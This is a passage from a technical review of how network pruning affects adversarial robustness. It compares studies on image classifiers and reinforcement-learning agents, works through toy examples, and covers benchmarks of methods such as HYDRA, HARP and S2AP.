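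Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, extended this calculation from one input to an average over many. They considered a linear classifier with accuracy t on each of two equally common classes. Its average L2 distance to the decision boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, is

r₂ = (t/2) · wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

and its accuracy under FGSM is at most

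r∞ ≤ (t/2) · wᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋) / ( ε‖w‖₁ )

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified images in each class, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The second formula gives only an upper limit, so a sparser w allows higher accuracy under FGSM but does not guarantee it.

Their experiments with linear classifiers fit the formulas. They trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, then repeatedly deleted a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate under FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.1. The average L2 distance to an adversarial example fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001, and didn't recover.

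### Why the rule breaks down in deep networks

Deleting an input's only weight in a linear model removes that input's influence, but in a deep network an input reaches the output along many paths whose effects can cancel. Suppose x₁ feeds two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both pass positive numbers on unchanged, and the score is 3h₁ − 2.9h₂. When x₁ is positive, the score has a slope of 0.1 in x₁. Deleting the smaller output weight raises the slope to 3, which makes the network 30 times as sensitive to that input, even though the sum of the absolute output weights falls from 5.9 to 3.

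Guo and colleagues tried to extend the theory to deep networks using the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which one class's lead over another can change near a given image. The safe radius is at least the lead divided by this constant. They proved that an upper limit on the constant's expected value falls as a developer deletes more weights at random.

This result is weaker than it may appear because the actual constant can rise while its upper limit falls, as in the example with two paths. Pruning also changes the lead, which the theorem doesn't cover. In practice, developers usually delete the smallest weights rather than random ones, then retrain the rest. Retraining can restore a lost cancellation or create a new weakness, so researchers have to test experimentally whether pruning helps.

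### Five studies with different answers

Experimental results conflicted from the start. *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) concluded that pruned networks are more vulnerable, while Guo and colleagues found them more robust up to a point. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) proposed pruning as a defence. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) found that mild pruning improved robustness slightly but heavy pruning reduced it greatly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (Vora, Patwari and colleagues, 2023) reported almost no effect.

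The table gives a typical result from each study. All five studies pruned networks trained on clean images, then retrained them on clean images.

| Study | Network | Removed | Retraining | Attack | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | small MNIST network | 98% of weights at once | 10 passes through the data | FGSM, 0.1 | 70.3% / 47.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | four networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | a growing share of weights | after each round | FGSM and three others | rises, then falls |
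| Jordao and Pedrini | ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 10% of filters at once | 200 passes | FGSM, 8/255 | 21.6% / 25.3% |
| Merkle and colleagues | ResNet18, ten ImageNet classes | 50% of weights | until accuracy stops improving | PGD, 1/255 | 34.8% / 37.7% |
| Merkle and colleagues | the same | 94% of weights, in four rounds | the same, after each round | PGD, 1/255 | 34.8% / 15.8% |
| Vora and colleagues | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 50% of filters | after each pruning step | PGD, 0.3, made on the unpruned network | 7.8% / 8.3% |

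Differences in the attacks and in the amount of pruning explain most of the disagreement.

### Attacks that are too weak or too strong

Wang and colleagues chose the sparsest networks that kept their clean accuracy and ran several attacks on them. The last column gives the results of a transfer attack from a substitute network.

| MNIST network | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | PGD, 0.3 | Substitute |
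|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 99.0% | 70.3% | 13.6% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| 98% of weights removed | 99.0% | 47.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| 75% of filters removed | 98.8% | 52.8% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 52.6% |

At a budget of 0.3, the unpruned network already had almost no robustness to PGD with 40 steps, so pruning could hardly reduce it. Pruning does seem to make the network much more vulnerable to FGSM. This could be because pruning brought adversarial examples closer to the inputs, or because it made the loss surface more linear, so that a single step found more of the examples already there. A PGD test at smaller budgets would have distinguished these explanations.

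The same gap between the attacks appeared on CIFAR-10. Removing 94% of a larger network's weights reduced its accuracy from 42.4% to 24.0% under the strongest FGSM attack and from 0.5% to 0.0% under PGD. Wang and colleagues suspect that pruning makes a network less robust by reducing its capacity to represent complicated boundaries. That is plausible, but this network is a poor test of it because its accuracy under PGD was almost zero even before pruning.

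Jordao and Pedrini's positive result has the opposite problem, because FGSM was their only gradient-based attack. Their other tests blurred images, changed the contrast or covered the centre with a black square. These changes resemble accidents more than deliberate attacks, because nobody searches for the most harmful version. The increase in accuracy from 21.6% to 25.3% under FGSM is weak evidence, because PGD at the same budget of 8/255 normally reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to almost zero.

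The effect of pruning also varied between networks. Under FGSM, removing filters raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by only 0.64 percentage points and lowered VGG16's by 2.21. Jordao and Pedrini suggest that pruning helps deeper networks more because they have more surplus capacity. This explanation fits their three networks, but three are too few to confirm it.

They also found that ResNet56 and its pruned version resisted each other's adversarial examples better than their own. Both had an accuracy between 32% and 34% on the other's examples, so the unpruned network benefited about as much as the pruned one. Testing only the pruned network on the unpruned network's examples would have made pruning look more protective than it was.

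Vora and colleagues ran only transfer tests, in which they made adversarial examples on an unpruned network and tried them on versions with 10% to 50% of the filters removed. This setup represents an attacker who downloads a public model and uses it to attack a company's smaller copy. They used a PGD budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, which is nearly ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Almost every network, pruned or not, had an accuracy between 4% and 9%, which is worse than guessing.

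At such a large budget, the test can show that attacks still transfer after pruning but can hardly detect a difference in robustness. The exceptions were MobileNet and DenseNet, which scored about 18% instead of 7% when 10% of their filters were removed by one criterion. This advantage disappeared when 20% were removed. Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness, but the unpruned networks had almost no robustness to these attacks, and the pruned networks were never tested against attacks made specifically for them.

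### Mild and extreme pruning

Merkle and colleagues avoided both problems by running every attack directly on the pruned network and choosing perturbation budgets at which the unpruned network still got some images right. They tested nine pruning methods on four networks, halving the number of remaining weights in each round and retraining before the next. The table shows their results for ResNet18 when they deleted the smallest weights across the whole network. The L2 attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

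| Weights removed | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | L2 attack, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.57% | 55.23% | 34.77% | 34.45% |
| 50% | 86.21% | 56.88% | 37.73% | 34.30% |
| 75% | 86.58% | 56.25% | 34.69% | 32.73% |
| 87.5% | 86.82% | 52.42% | 25.78% | 30.86% |
| 94% | 86.01% | 42.81% | 15.78% | 23.59% |

Clean accuracy is highest with 87.5% of the weights removed, but by then accuracy under PGD at 1/255 has fallen by nine points. At 94% sparsity, the network is still slightly more accurate on clean images than the original, while its accuracy under PGD has more than halved. The margin rule may explain this, because clean accuracy requires only positive margins, while robustness requires margins that are large compared with the network's sensitivity to changes in the input.

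The gains at 50% sparsity may not be real. Merkle and colleagues used 256 test images for this network, so a single measured accuracy of about 35% has a standard error of about three percentage points, as large as the biggest PGD gain in the table. They averaged each network's results over five training runs, which reduces variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having few images. A drop of 19 points is far too large to be explained by the small number of images.

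They ran no black-box attacks because they considered gradient masking irrelevant to pruning. That is reasonable for a pruned network made of ordinary layers, although the ballot classifiers show that an undefended network can also mask its gradient. The L2 attack offers some reassurance because it uses differences between raw scores, which avoids the rounding problem that affected those classifiers.

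Guo and colleagues also found a turning point when they pruned and retrained two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks. Robustness to both L∞ and L2 attacks rose until sparsity reached a threshold, then fell. Their L∞ attacks were FGSM and a variant with a random first step, so the L∞ gains may not hold under PGD. The L2 evidence is better because their L2 attacks included Carlini and Wagner's.

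To examine extreme sparsity, they tested two published networks that an earlier method had compressed by 56 and 108 times.

| MNIST network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average L2 distance to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | none | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | none | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The compressed LeNet-300-100 did better under FGSM, but a smaller L2 change could fool it. Similarly, in the linear example, deleting many small weights greatly weakens an L∞ attacker but hardly affects an L2 attacker. The compressed LeNet-5 did worse on both measures. Guo and colleagues warn that robustness can fall sharply before clean accuracy does, so a developer who prunes heavily should test robustness as well as clean accuracy.

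Wang and colleagues' finding that pruning to 98% sparsity does harm is therefore compatible with the finding that removing half the weights does little damage. None of these results makes pruning a useful defence for an ordinarily trained network. At a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, the best result in Merkle and colleagues' table was below 38%.

### Regularisation and retraining

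Jordao and Pedrini propose that any small gain from mild pruning may come from regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. This explanation fits Nakkiran's toy experiment, in which a network became fragile by fitting wrong labels. Merkle and colleagues similarly suggest that mild pruning mainly removes parts of the network that control its behaviour in regions with little training data, where adversarial examples may lie.

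If regularisation is responsible, other ways of regularising should have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights during training, without pruning. The accuracy of LeNet-300-100 under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, and the average L2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 1.32 to 1.59. With a penalty strong enough to deactivate 95% of the units feeding the last layer, the figures fell to 21.0% and 1.14. As with pruning, robustness rose and then fell, while clean accuracy stayed near 98%.

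The choice of filters also seems to matter little. Jordao and Pedrini compared five criteria for deciding which filters to remove from ResNet56, and all of them raised FGSM accuracy by between 3.0 and 4.3 points. They then removed one filter at a time without retraining. Removing any one of about 80% of the filters raised FGSM accuracy at least slightly while lowering clean accuracy by no more than one point. Almost any small disturbance may make this single-step attack slightly less effective, which is a more likely explanation than 80% of the filters each carrying a distinct weakness.

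Fine-tuning the weights that survived pruning raised FGSM accuracy by 3.68 points. Retraining the pruned architecture from new random weights raised it by 3.64 points in the better of two training schedules. The smaller architecture therefore probably accounts for more of the gain than the choice of weights. If pruning worked by deleting fragile weights and keeping robust ones, retraining from random weights should have lost most of the gain. Methods such as HYDRA try to get more benefit from the choice of weights by selecting them for their effect on robust accuracy.

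Extra training can also confuse the comparison between pruned and unpruned networks. Vora and colleagues trained their unpruned networks for only ten passes through the data and fine-tuned the pruned ones after each pruning step. MobileNet's clean accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.7% after they removed 10% of its filters. They attribute this rise partly to the additional training. A fair test would give the unpruned network the same number of extra passes.

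Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't appear to add robustness by itself. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that it recovered none in pruned networks that had received ordinary training. Three passes of fine-tuning on adversarial examples brought these networks within about 5% of the robustness of a network with full adversarial training, but this gain came from the adversarial examples rather than from pruning.

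### Removing the weights that adversarial examples use

A more direct approach is to find the weights that contribute most to errors on adversarial examples and delete those. O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, tested this in four steps:

1. The developer runs PGD on the trained network to make adversarial versions of the training images.
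2. For each weight, the developer adds up the training gradient of the loss over these images.
3. The developer deletes the weights with the largest positive totals, because raising any of them would raise the loss on adversarial examples.
4. The developer fine-tunes the remaining weights for 40 passes through the data.

This rule ignores the sign of the weight, so it can delete weights that were helping the network resist the attack. A positive gradient g means that lowering the weight a little would reduce the loss, but deleting a weight θ moves it to zero, which changes the loss by roughly −gθ. If g = 0.4 and θ = 0.5, deletion lowers the loss by about 0.2. If θ = −0.5 instead, deletion raises the weight to zero, and the loss rises by about 0.2.

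O'Brien Weiss and colleagues applied the method to four CIFAR-10 networks, removing between 50% and 97% of the weights. They ranked the weights either across the whole network or separately within each layer. Ranking within each layer usually left a network that could no longer learn the task. Ranking across the whole network reduced clean accuracy slightly more than conventional pruning did, but made the networks highly resistant to adversarial examples transferred from the unpruned network. Accuracy on those examples was never far below clean accuracy.

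This protection disappeared when the researchers attacked the pruned networks directly with ten-step PGD at 8/255. No pruning method kept enough accuracy for them to call it a defence. They conclude that greedy adversarial pruning moves the adversarial examples without eliminating them.

A large change to the network would explain this result even if the method removed no weakness. Ordinary pruning keeps the large weights and therefore most of the original function. Greedy adversarial pruning deletes many large weights, so fine-tuning the remaining ones produces a rather different function. Randomly pruned networks also resisted transferred examples well at low sparsity, although random pruning does not target fragile weights.

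The method may still hinder an attacker who has only the public, unpruned network. But that attacker could prune the network the same way and attack the result, or query the target directly. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested neither approach. They also made all their adversarial examples from training images, including those used to measure resistance to transfer. They had used adversarial versions of the same training data to choose which weights to delete, so part of the resistance may be specific to those images.

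### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer for a given input. Failed attacks can't prove this. In the linear model, the safe radius gives an exact certificate. In a deep network, an exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so a program calculates limits on what each unit can output and combines them. This method may fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

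Pruning can make a network easier to certify without making it more robust. Suppose two hidden units receive the same number a, and each outputs a if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Changes within the budget can move a anywhere between −1 and 3, and the score includes the term 2h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two outputs. This term is always zero because the outputs are always equal. A simple program that bounds each output separately, between 0 and 3, can only bound the term between −6 and 6. If the rest of the network guarantees a lead of 5, the program cannot certify the answer, because −6 would outweigh that lead. If the developer deletes both units, the program can certify the answer, even though the network computes the same function as before.

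Units like these, whose outputs can switch between zero and positive under changes within the budget, are called unstable. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a pruning method that targets them. According to Vora and colleagues, the method uses a unit's instability to measure its sensitivity to adversarial changes, and removes the most unstable units. Such pruning could make the network less sensitive, make its behaviour easier to prove, or both. Running strong attacks before and after pruning can help distinguish these effects. If certified accuracy rises but accuracy under attack doesn't, pruning has mainly made the network's behaviour easier to prove.

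### A theorem about pruned agents

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The network controls an agent, such as a simulated robot, and the attacker slightly alters what the agent observes at each step. For common kinds of network, they prove that

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

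V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is the total under the worst attack with budget ε. The factor α depends on the size of the rewards and the weight given to future ones, and c depends on how randomly the agent acts. L̃ is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, calculated by multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights. Deleting a weight never increases a layer's measure, so pruning can lower the limit on the reward lost to an attack but never raise it.

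The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because it proves only that pruning cannot worsen an upper limit. The actual loss can still rise. In the earlier example with two cancelling paths, deleting the weight of −2.9 lowers L̃ from 5.9 to 4.2 but raises the true slope from 0.1 to 3.

The limit can also be too high to be informative. If a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, and no single reward exceeds R in size, then

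α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 R. For a network with three layers, each of size 2, L̃ is 8. If the network's actions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, c is about 0.4. With an attack budget of 0.075, the theorem then limits the loss to about 4,700 R. But the total reward always lies between −100 R and 100 R, so no attack could reduce it by more than 200 R. Even if pruning lowered the limit by 90%, to about 470 R, the limit would still be too high to be useful. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be loose, and give a tighter one that pruning doesn't necessarily lower.

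Even a perfectly tight limit of this kind would not show whether the agent performs well. If the developer deletes every weight, L̃ is zero and no attack can reduce the reward, but the agent is useless because it ignores its observations. The theorem covers the gap between the rewards with and without an attack, which is zero for an agent that always fails. A further theorem by Pedley and colleagues adds the performance lost through pruning to the loss from an attack. This total may rise or fall as sparsity increases.

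The main theorem also assumes that the surviving weights stay the same, but further training can enlarge them and raise L̃ again. In the experiments, Pedley and colleagues pruned gradually during training, so the theorem did not guarantee that robustness would improve from one stage to the next.

They trained three simulated robots and attacked their observations in four ways, from random noise to changes that a separately trained critic judged most harmful. The most reliable pruning method deleted the smallest weights. Each robot tolerated a different amount of pruning:

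- Hopper, a one-legged robot, became more robust up to about 40% sparsity, after which its ordinary performance deteriorated.
- Walker2d, which has two legs, also improved at first, but its robustness collapsed beyond 50%.
- HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70%.

At moderate sparsity, pruned networks earned 1.1 to 1.6 times the rewards of the unpruned network under attack. These figures probably overstate the benefit of pruning somewhat. Pedley and colleagues chose the sparsity for each method after seeing which had the best average of ordinary performance and performance under attack, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be partly due to luck.

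Their unpruned baseline was not an ordinary network either, because its training included a penalty for changing its actions when an attacker altered the observations. For Hopper, they also pruned networks trained without this penalty and again found gains, so the benefit of pruning did not depend on it. The gains were largest against attacks designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible, and smaller and less consistent against attacks that steered it towards situations the critic rated as bad.

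## Pruning chosen for robustness

An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness to lose at the usual perturbation budgets, but pruning can damage the robustness of an adversarially trained one. Adversarial pruning is meant to shrink an adversarially trained network for use on a small device while keeping it robust. Most methods try only to preserve robustness, though a few experiments suggest that a developer can create it just by choosing which weights to delete.

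### Why deleting the smallest weights costs robustness

The simplest approach is to delete the smallest weights of an adversarially trained network and fine-tune the rest on adversarial examples. Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, argued that this is hard because robustness needs a much larger network than clean accuracy does. They also found that training a small network from scratch does not avoid the problem.

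*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how pruning affects the robustness of VGG-16, a standard image network. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network had 51.9% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Deleting the smallest 90% of the weights reduced this to 47.7%, and deleting 99% reduced it to 34.1%, even after adversarial fine-tuning. A compact network of the same size as the 99% pruned one, trained from scratch, reached only 24.6%.

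Li, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* that adversarial training leaves fewer weights close to zero than ordinary training does. Cutting the smallest weights therefore removes more of what the network was using. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) found a related effect on MNIST in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. When they set random weights to zero to imitate faulty hardware, adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones.

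Deliberate pruning did far less damage in the same study. When Dangarikar and Merkel deleted the smallest 80% of the weights and retrained, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 fell from 91.2% to 89.6%. MNIST is an easy task, so the network probably had weights to spare. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because that task leaves fewer spare weights.

A weight's size is also a poor guide to its value under attack. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, 1), a typical class A input is (0.1, 0.6), and the developer can keep only one weight. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.15.

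| Weight kept | Score without attack | Largest reduction by an attacker | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Either weight alone is enough to classify the clean input correctly. Magnitude pruning keeps the larger weight, which multiplies a weak signal that the attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of signal a non-robust feature, and here pruning keeps it and removes the robust feature.

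### Learning which weights to keep

HYDRA chooses the weights by their effect on the adversarial training loss:

1. The developer trains the full network on adversarial examples.
2. The developer gives every weight a score, which starts out proportional to the weight itself.
3. For each batch of images, the developer keeps only the weights whose scores are largest in size, sets the others to zero, and runs PGD against this pruned network.
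4. The developer computes the loss on the altered images and adjusts all the scores to lower it, including the scores of the weights that are currently switched off. The weights themselves don't change.
5. After 20 passes through the data, the developer permanently deletes the weights with the lowest scores and fine-tunes the rest with adversarial training for 100 passes.

As a formula, the developer looks for the scores s that

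minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(θ ⊙ M(s), x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

Here M(s) is the mask with a one for each of the k highest-ranked weights and a zero for the rest. This is the two-level problem of adversarial training, except that the developer adjusts the scores instead of the weights.

A tiny change in a score usually doesn't change the mask, so the derivative of M is zero almost everywhere. HYDRA replaces that derivative with 1 on the backward pass, as BPDA does for the sign function.

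The classifier with w = (2, 1) shows how pruning by score can keep a smaller weight over a larger one. Dividing both weights by the larger one gives starting scores of 1 and 0.5, so the first weight is on and the second is off. The attacker lowers the first input from 0.1 to −0.05 and leaves the second unchanged because it has no effect on the output. The output is now −0.1, and the usual loss has a slope of about +0.05 with respect to the first mask entry and −0.32 with respect to the second. With a step size of 1, the scores move to 0.95 and 0.82, and after another step to 0.90 and 1.13. The second weight now has the higher score, so it is kept instead of the first, and the worst-case output rises to 0.45.

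The next table gives robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Deleting the smallest weights | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Learned scores, random starting values | 44.9% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |

With random starting scores, the search did worse than magnitude pruning at the two lower sparsities. A weight's size is evidently a useful starting score, which the search can then correct using the adversarial loss. HYDRA still deleted most of the very small weights, but it sometimes kept a small weight and deleted a larger one.

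Ye and colleagues' method uses an optimisation technique called ADMM. It alternates between adversarial training, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards a sparse copy of the network, and updating that copy by keeping only the largest weights. Sehwag and colleagues compared this method with HYDRA, starting from the same adversarially trained VGG-16, which had 44.2% robust accuracy. At 90% sparsity, the ADMM method reached 44.4% and HYDRA 45.1%, so neither lost robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, the figures were 34.1% and 37.9%.

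HYDRA reduces the damage from pruning but doesn't prevent it on harder tasks. On ImageNet, against perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%. Removing whole filters reduced robust accuracy more than removing individual weights. When half of VGG-16's filters were removed, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% when the filters were chosen by magnitude.

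Sehwag and colleagues also combined HYDRA with training methods that produce certificates. With one of these methods, using HYDRA to delete 90% of a network's weights raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.5% to 47.0% at a budget of 2/255. Magnitude pruning raised it to 46.9%, so HYDRA's careful choice of weights was not the reason for the gain. Pruning may have made the network's behaviour easier to verify, or the additional training may have helped.

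### What stronger attacks found

One of HYDRA's results suggested that pruning could increase robustness. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, deleting 90% of the weights of a wide residual network raised its robust accuracy from 60.1% to 62.8% under PGD. Li and colleagues later attacked a HYDRA network with the same design, sparsity and clean accuracy, at the same budget of 8/255:

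| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4% |
| FGSM | 88.8% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 43.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 38.3% |
| AutoAttack | 30.6% |

The identical clean accuracy suggests that this was the published network. Its accuracy kept falling as the attacks got stronger, so the attack that gave 62.8% probably missed most of the adversarial examples. The unpruned network's robustness may have been overestimated too, in which case the apparent gain of 2.7 points does not show whether pruning helped.

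This was an extreme case, but smaller overestimates were common. *Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve pruned CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack. The networks came from HYDRA, the ADMM method and ATMC, which combines pruning with storing weights at lower precision. The table shows the six networks at 95% sparsity.

| Method | Network | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
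|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 42.8% | 35.7% |
| ADMM | ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| ADMM | VGG-16 | 44.0% | 38.2% |
| HYDRA | WideResNet-28-4 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| HYDRA | VGG-16 | 48.7% | 45.1% |

Robust accuracy fell for eleven of the twelve networks. Each was tested on 1,000 images, which gives its accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller drops are not convincing individually. The size of the drops is plausible, though, because Li and colleagues also found a drop for HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity. The original figure for that network was 49.5%, this test gave 46.7%, and Li and colleagues measured 45.5%.

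Unpruned networks also usually do worse under AutoAttack than under PGD, so these drops show that the papers overstated robustness, but not how much robustness pruning destroyed.

*Samples on Thin Ice* also examined which clean images the networks misclassified after pruning. Piras and colleagues estimated each test image's distance to the unpruned network's decision boundary by searching for the smallest change to the image that altered the network's classification. They then compared the images that only the unpruned network classified correctly with those that both the pruned and unpruned networks did. In random pairs with one image from each group, the newly misclassified image was closer to the boundary 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the network.

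Pruning therefore seems to shift the decision boundary slightly, which changes how the network classifies images close to it. In HYDRA's wide residual network at 90% sparsity, 3.17% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified and 1.51% went the other way, so clean accuracy fell. An image very close to the boundary already had an adversarial example within the attack budget, so misclassifying it doesn't lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is affected by images just outside the attacker's reach, which a small shift of the boundary can bring within it. Piras and colleagues proposed weighting training images by their distance from the boundary, but did not test this.

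### Comparing pruned networks with their originals

Piras and colleagues later surveyed more than 50 papers and found 26 adversarial pruning methods. Fifteen prune after training, as HYDRA does. Six look for a sparse network and then train it from its starting weights, except for one that doesn't train it at all. The other five prune during training and usually let deleted weights grow back. The methods also differ in whether they remove weights or filters, whether they prune the same share of every layer, and how they rank candidates for removal. Only nine of the 26 papers had used AutoAttack.

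For the survey's benchmark, Piras and colleagues reran the methods with usable code and attacked every network with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FlyingBird has no unpruned original because it prunes during training.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
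| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| ADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

None of the pruned networks was as robust as its original. HARP, the best method at extreme sparsity, lost four points when it removed 99% of the weights. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust original, without using adversarial examples. It matched HARP at 90% sparsity but did much worse at 99%.

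Elsewhere in the benchmark, HYDRA raised VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 43.8% at 90% sparsity, and HARP raised ResNet-18 on SVHN from 42.1% to 45.4%. Much of the code was not written for SVHN, and Piras and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks also received additional adversarial training during fine-tuning, so the gains may not come from pruning.

HARP and FlyingBird were the most consistent methods, and both adjust how much they remove from each layer. Layers differ greatly in size. If a network has one layer with 1,000 weights and another with a million, removing 99% of each leaves the small layer with only ten, which may be too few to pass on the information later layers need. Removing 99% of the network's weights overall could leave the small layer untouched and take slightly more from the large one.

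How sparsity is divided among layers can matter more than how a method ranks the weights. Piras and colleagues combined magnitude pruning with LAMP, a simple formula that sets each layer's sparsity with no extra computation. At 99% sparsity, this raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 30.0% to 37.0%, close to the ADMM method and well above PwoA. Most papers on complicated criteria had not compared them with such a simple baseline.

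Li and colleagues' Twin-Rep was the most robust method for pruning filters in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. During training, it writes each weight as the product of two numbers and trains both. Multiplying two small numbers gives a much smaller one, for example 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so many weights end up near zero and deleting them does little harm. With 90% of its filters removed, ResNet-18 had 44.3% robust accuracy. The original paper's figures were also too high. With 90% of individual weights removed, it reported 49.3% accuracy under PGD, while the benchmark found 42.9%.

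The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Of the three leading methods for pruning individual weights, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird at budgets near the standard 8/255, and HYDRA against large perturbations. A developer who compares the methods at a single budget may choose one that is less robust at another.

### Making the choice of weights more stable

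Scores near the cut-off are a weak point of HYDRA and HARP. If one weight has a score of 0.501 and another 0.499, a tiny update can prune the first and restore the second. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation to the scores. At each step, it finds a small change to the scores that raises the adversarial loss as much as possible, computes the gradient at the changed scores, and uses that gradient to update the original scores. This favours masks that remain good when the scores shift a little, and takes about 15% more computing time.

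The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over several runs. The adversarially trained original had 49.4%.

| Method | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 47.6% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 36.1% |
| HYDRA with S2AP | 48.3% | 47.3% | 44.2% | 37.2% |
| HARP | 48.9% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.2% |
| HARP with S2AP | 50.1% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 43.0% |

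S2AP's gains are small but appear in almost every CIFAR-10 test. On SVHN, its effect is inconsistent. With HYDRA on a wide residual network, S2AP lowered robust accuracy from 44.0% to 38.9% at 95% sparsity but raised it from 31.2% to 42.4% at 99%. Results also vary between papers by more than S2AP usually adds. For HARP at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 42.2% in the S2AP paper and 45.5% in the earlier benchmark.

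With S2AP, HARP's network at 90% sparsity was one point more robust than the unpruned original, but the gain probably came from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the pruned network scored 49.6%, almost the same as the original, so the selection of weights had preserved robustness. The pruned network then had 100 passes of fine-tuning with a related technique that makes training less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The original had neither the extra passes nor the technique.

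On ImageNet, the same combination lost robustness at every sparsity. Robust accuracy fell from 36.8% in the original ResNet-50 to 34.6% with 80% of the weights removed and 15.8% with 99% removed. Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer, a design that earlier adversarial pruning methods had not covered. At 20% sparsity, S2AP raised its robust accuracy from 26.5% to 27.9%.

### Selecting a network from random weights

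All these methods start with weights that adversarial training has already made robust. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the weights at random values and learned only a score for each one. The network keeps the weights with the highest scores, and a surrogate gradient updates all the scores, a technique HYDRA borrowed. On ImageNet, they found a subnetwork of random weights as accurate as a trained ResNet-34.

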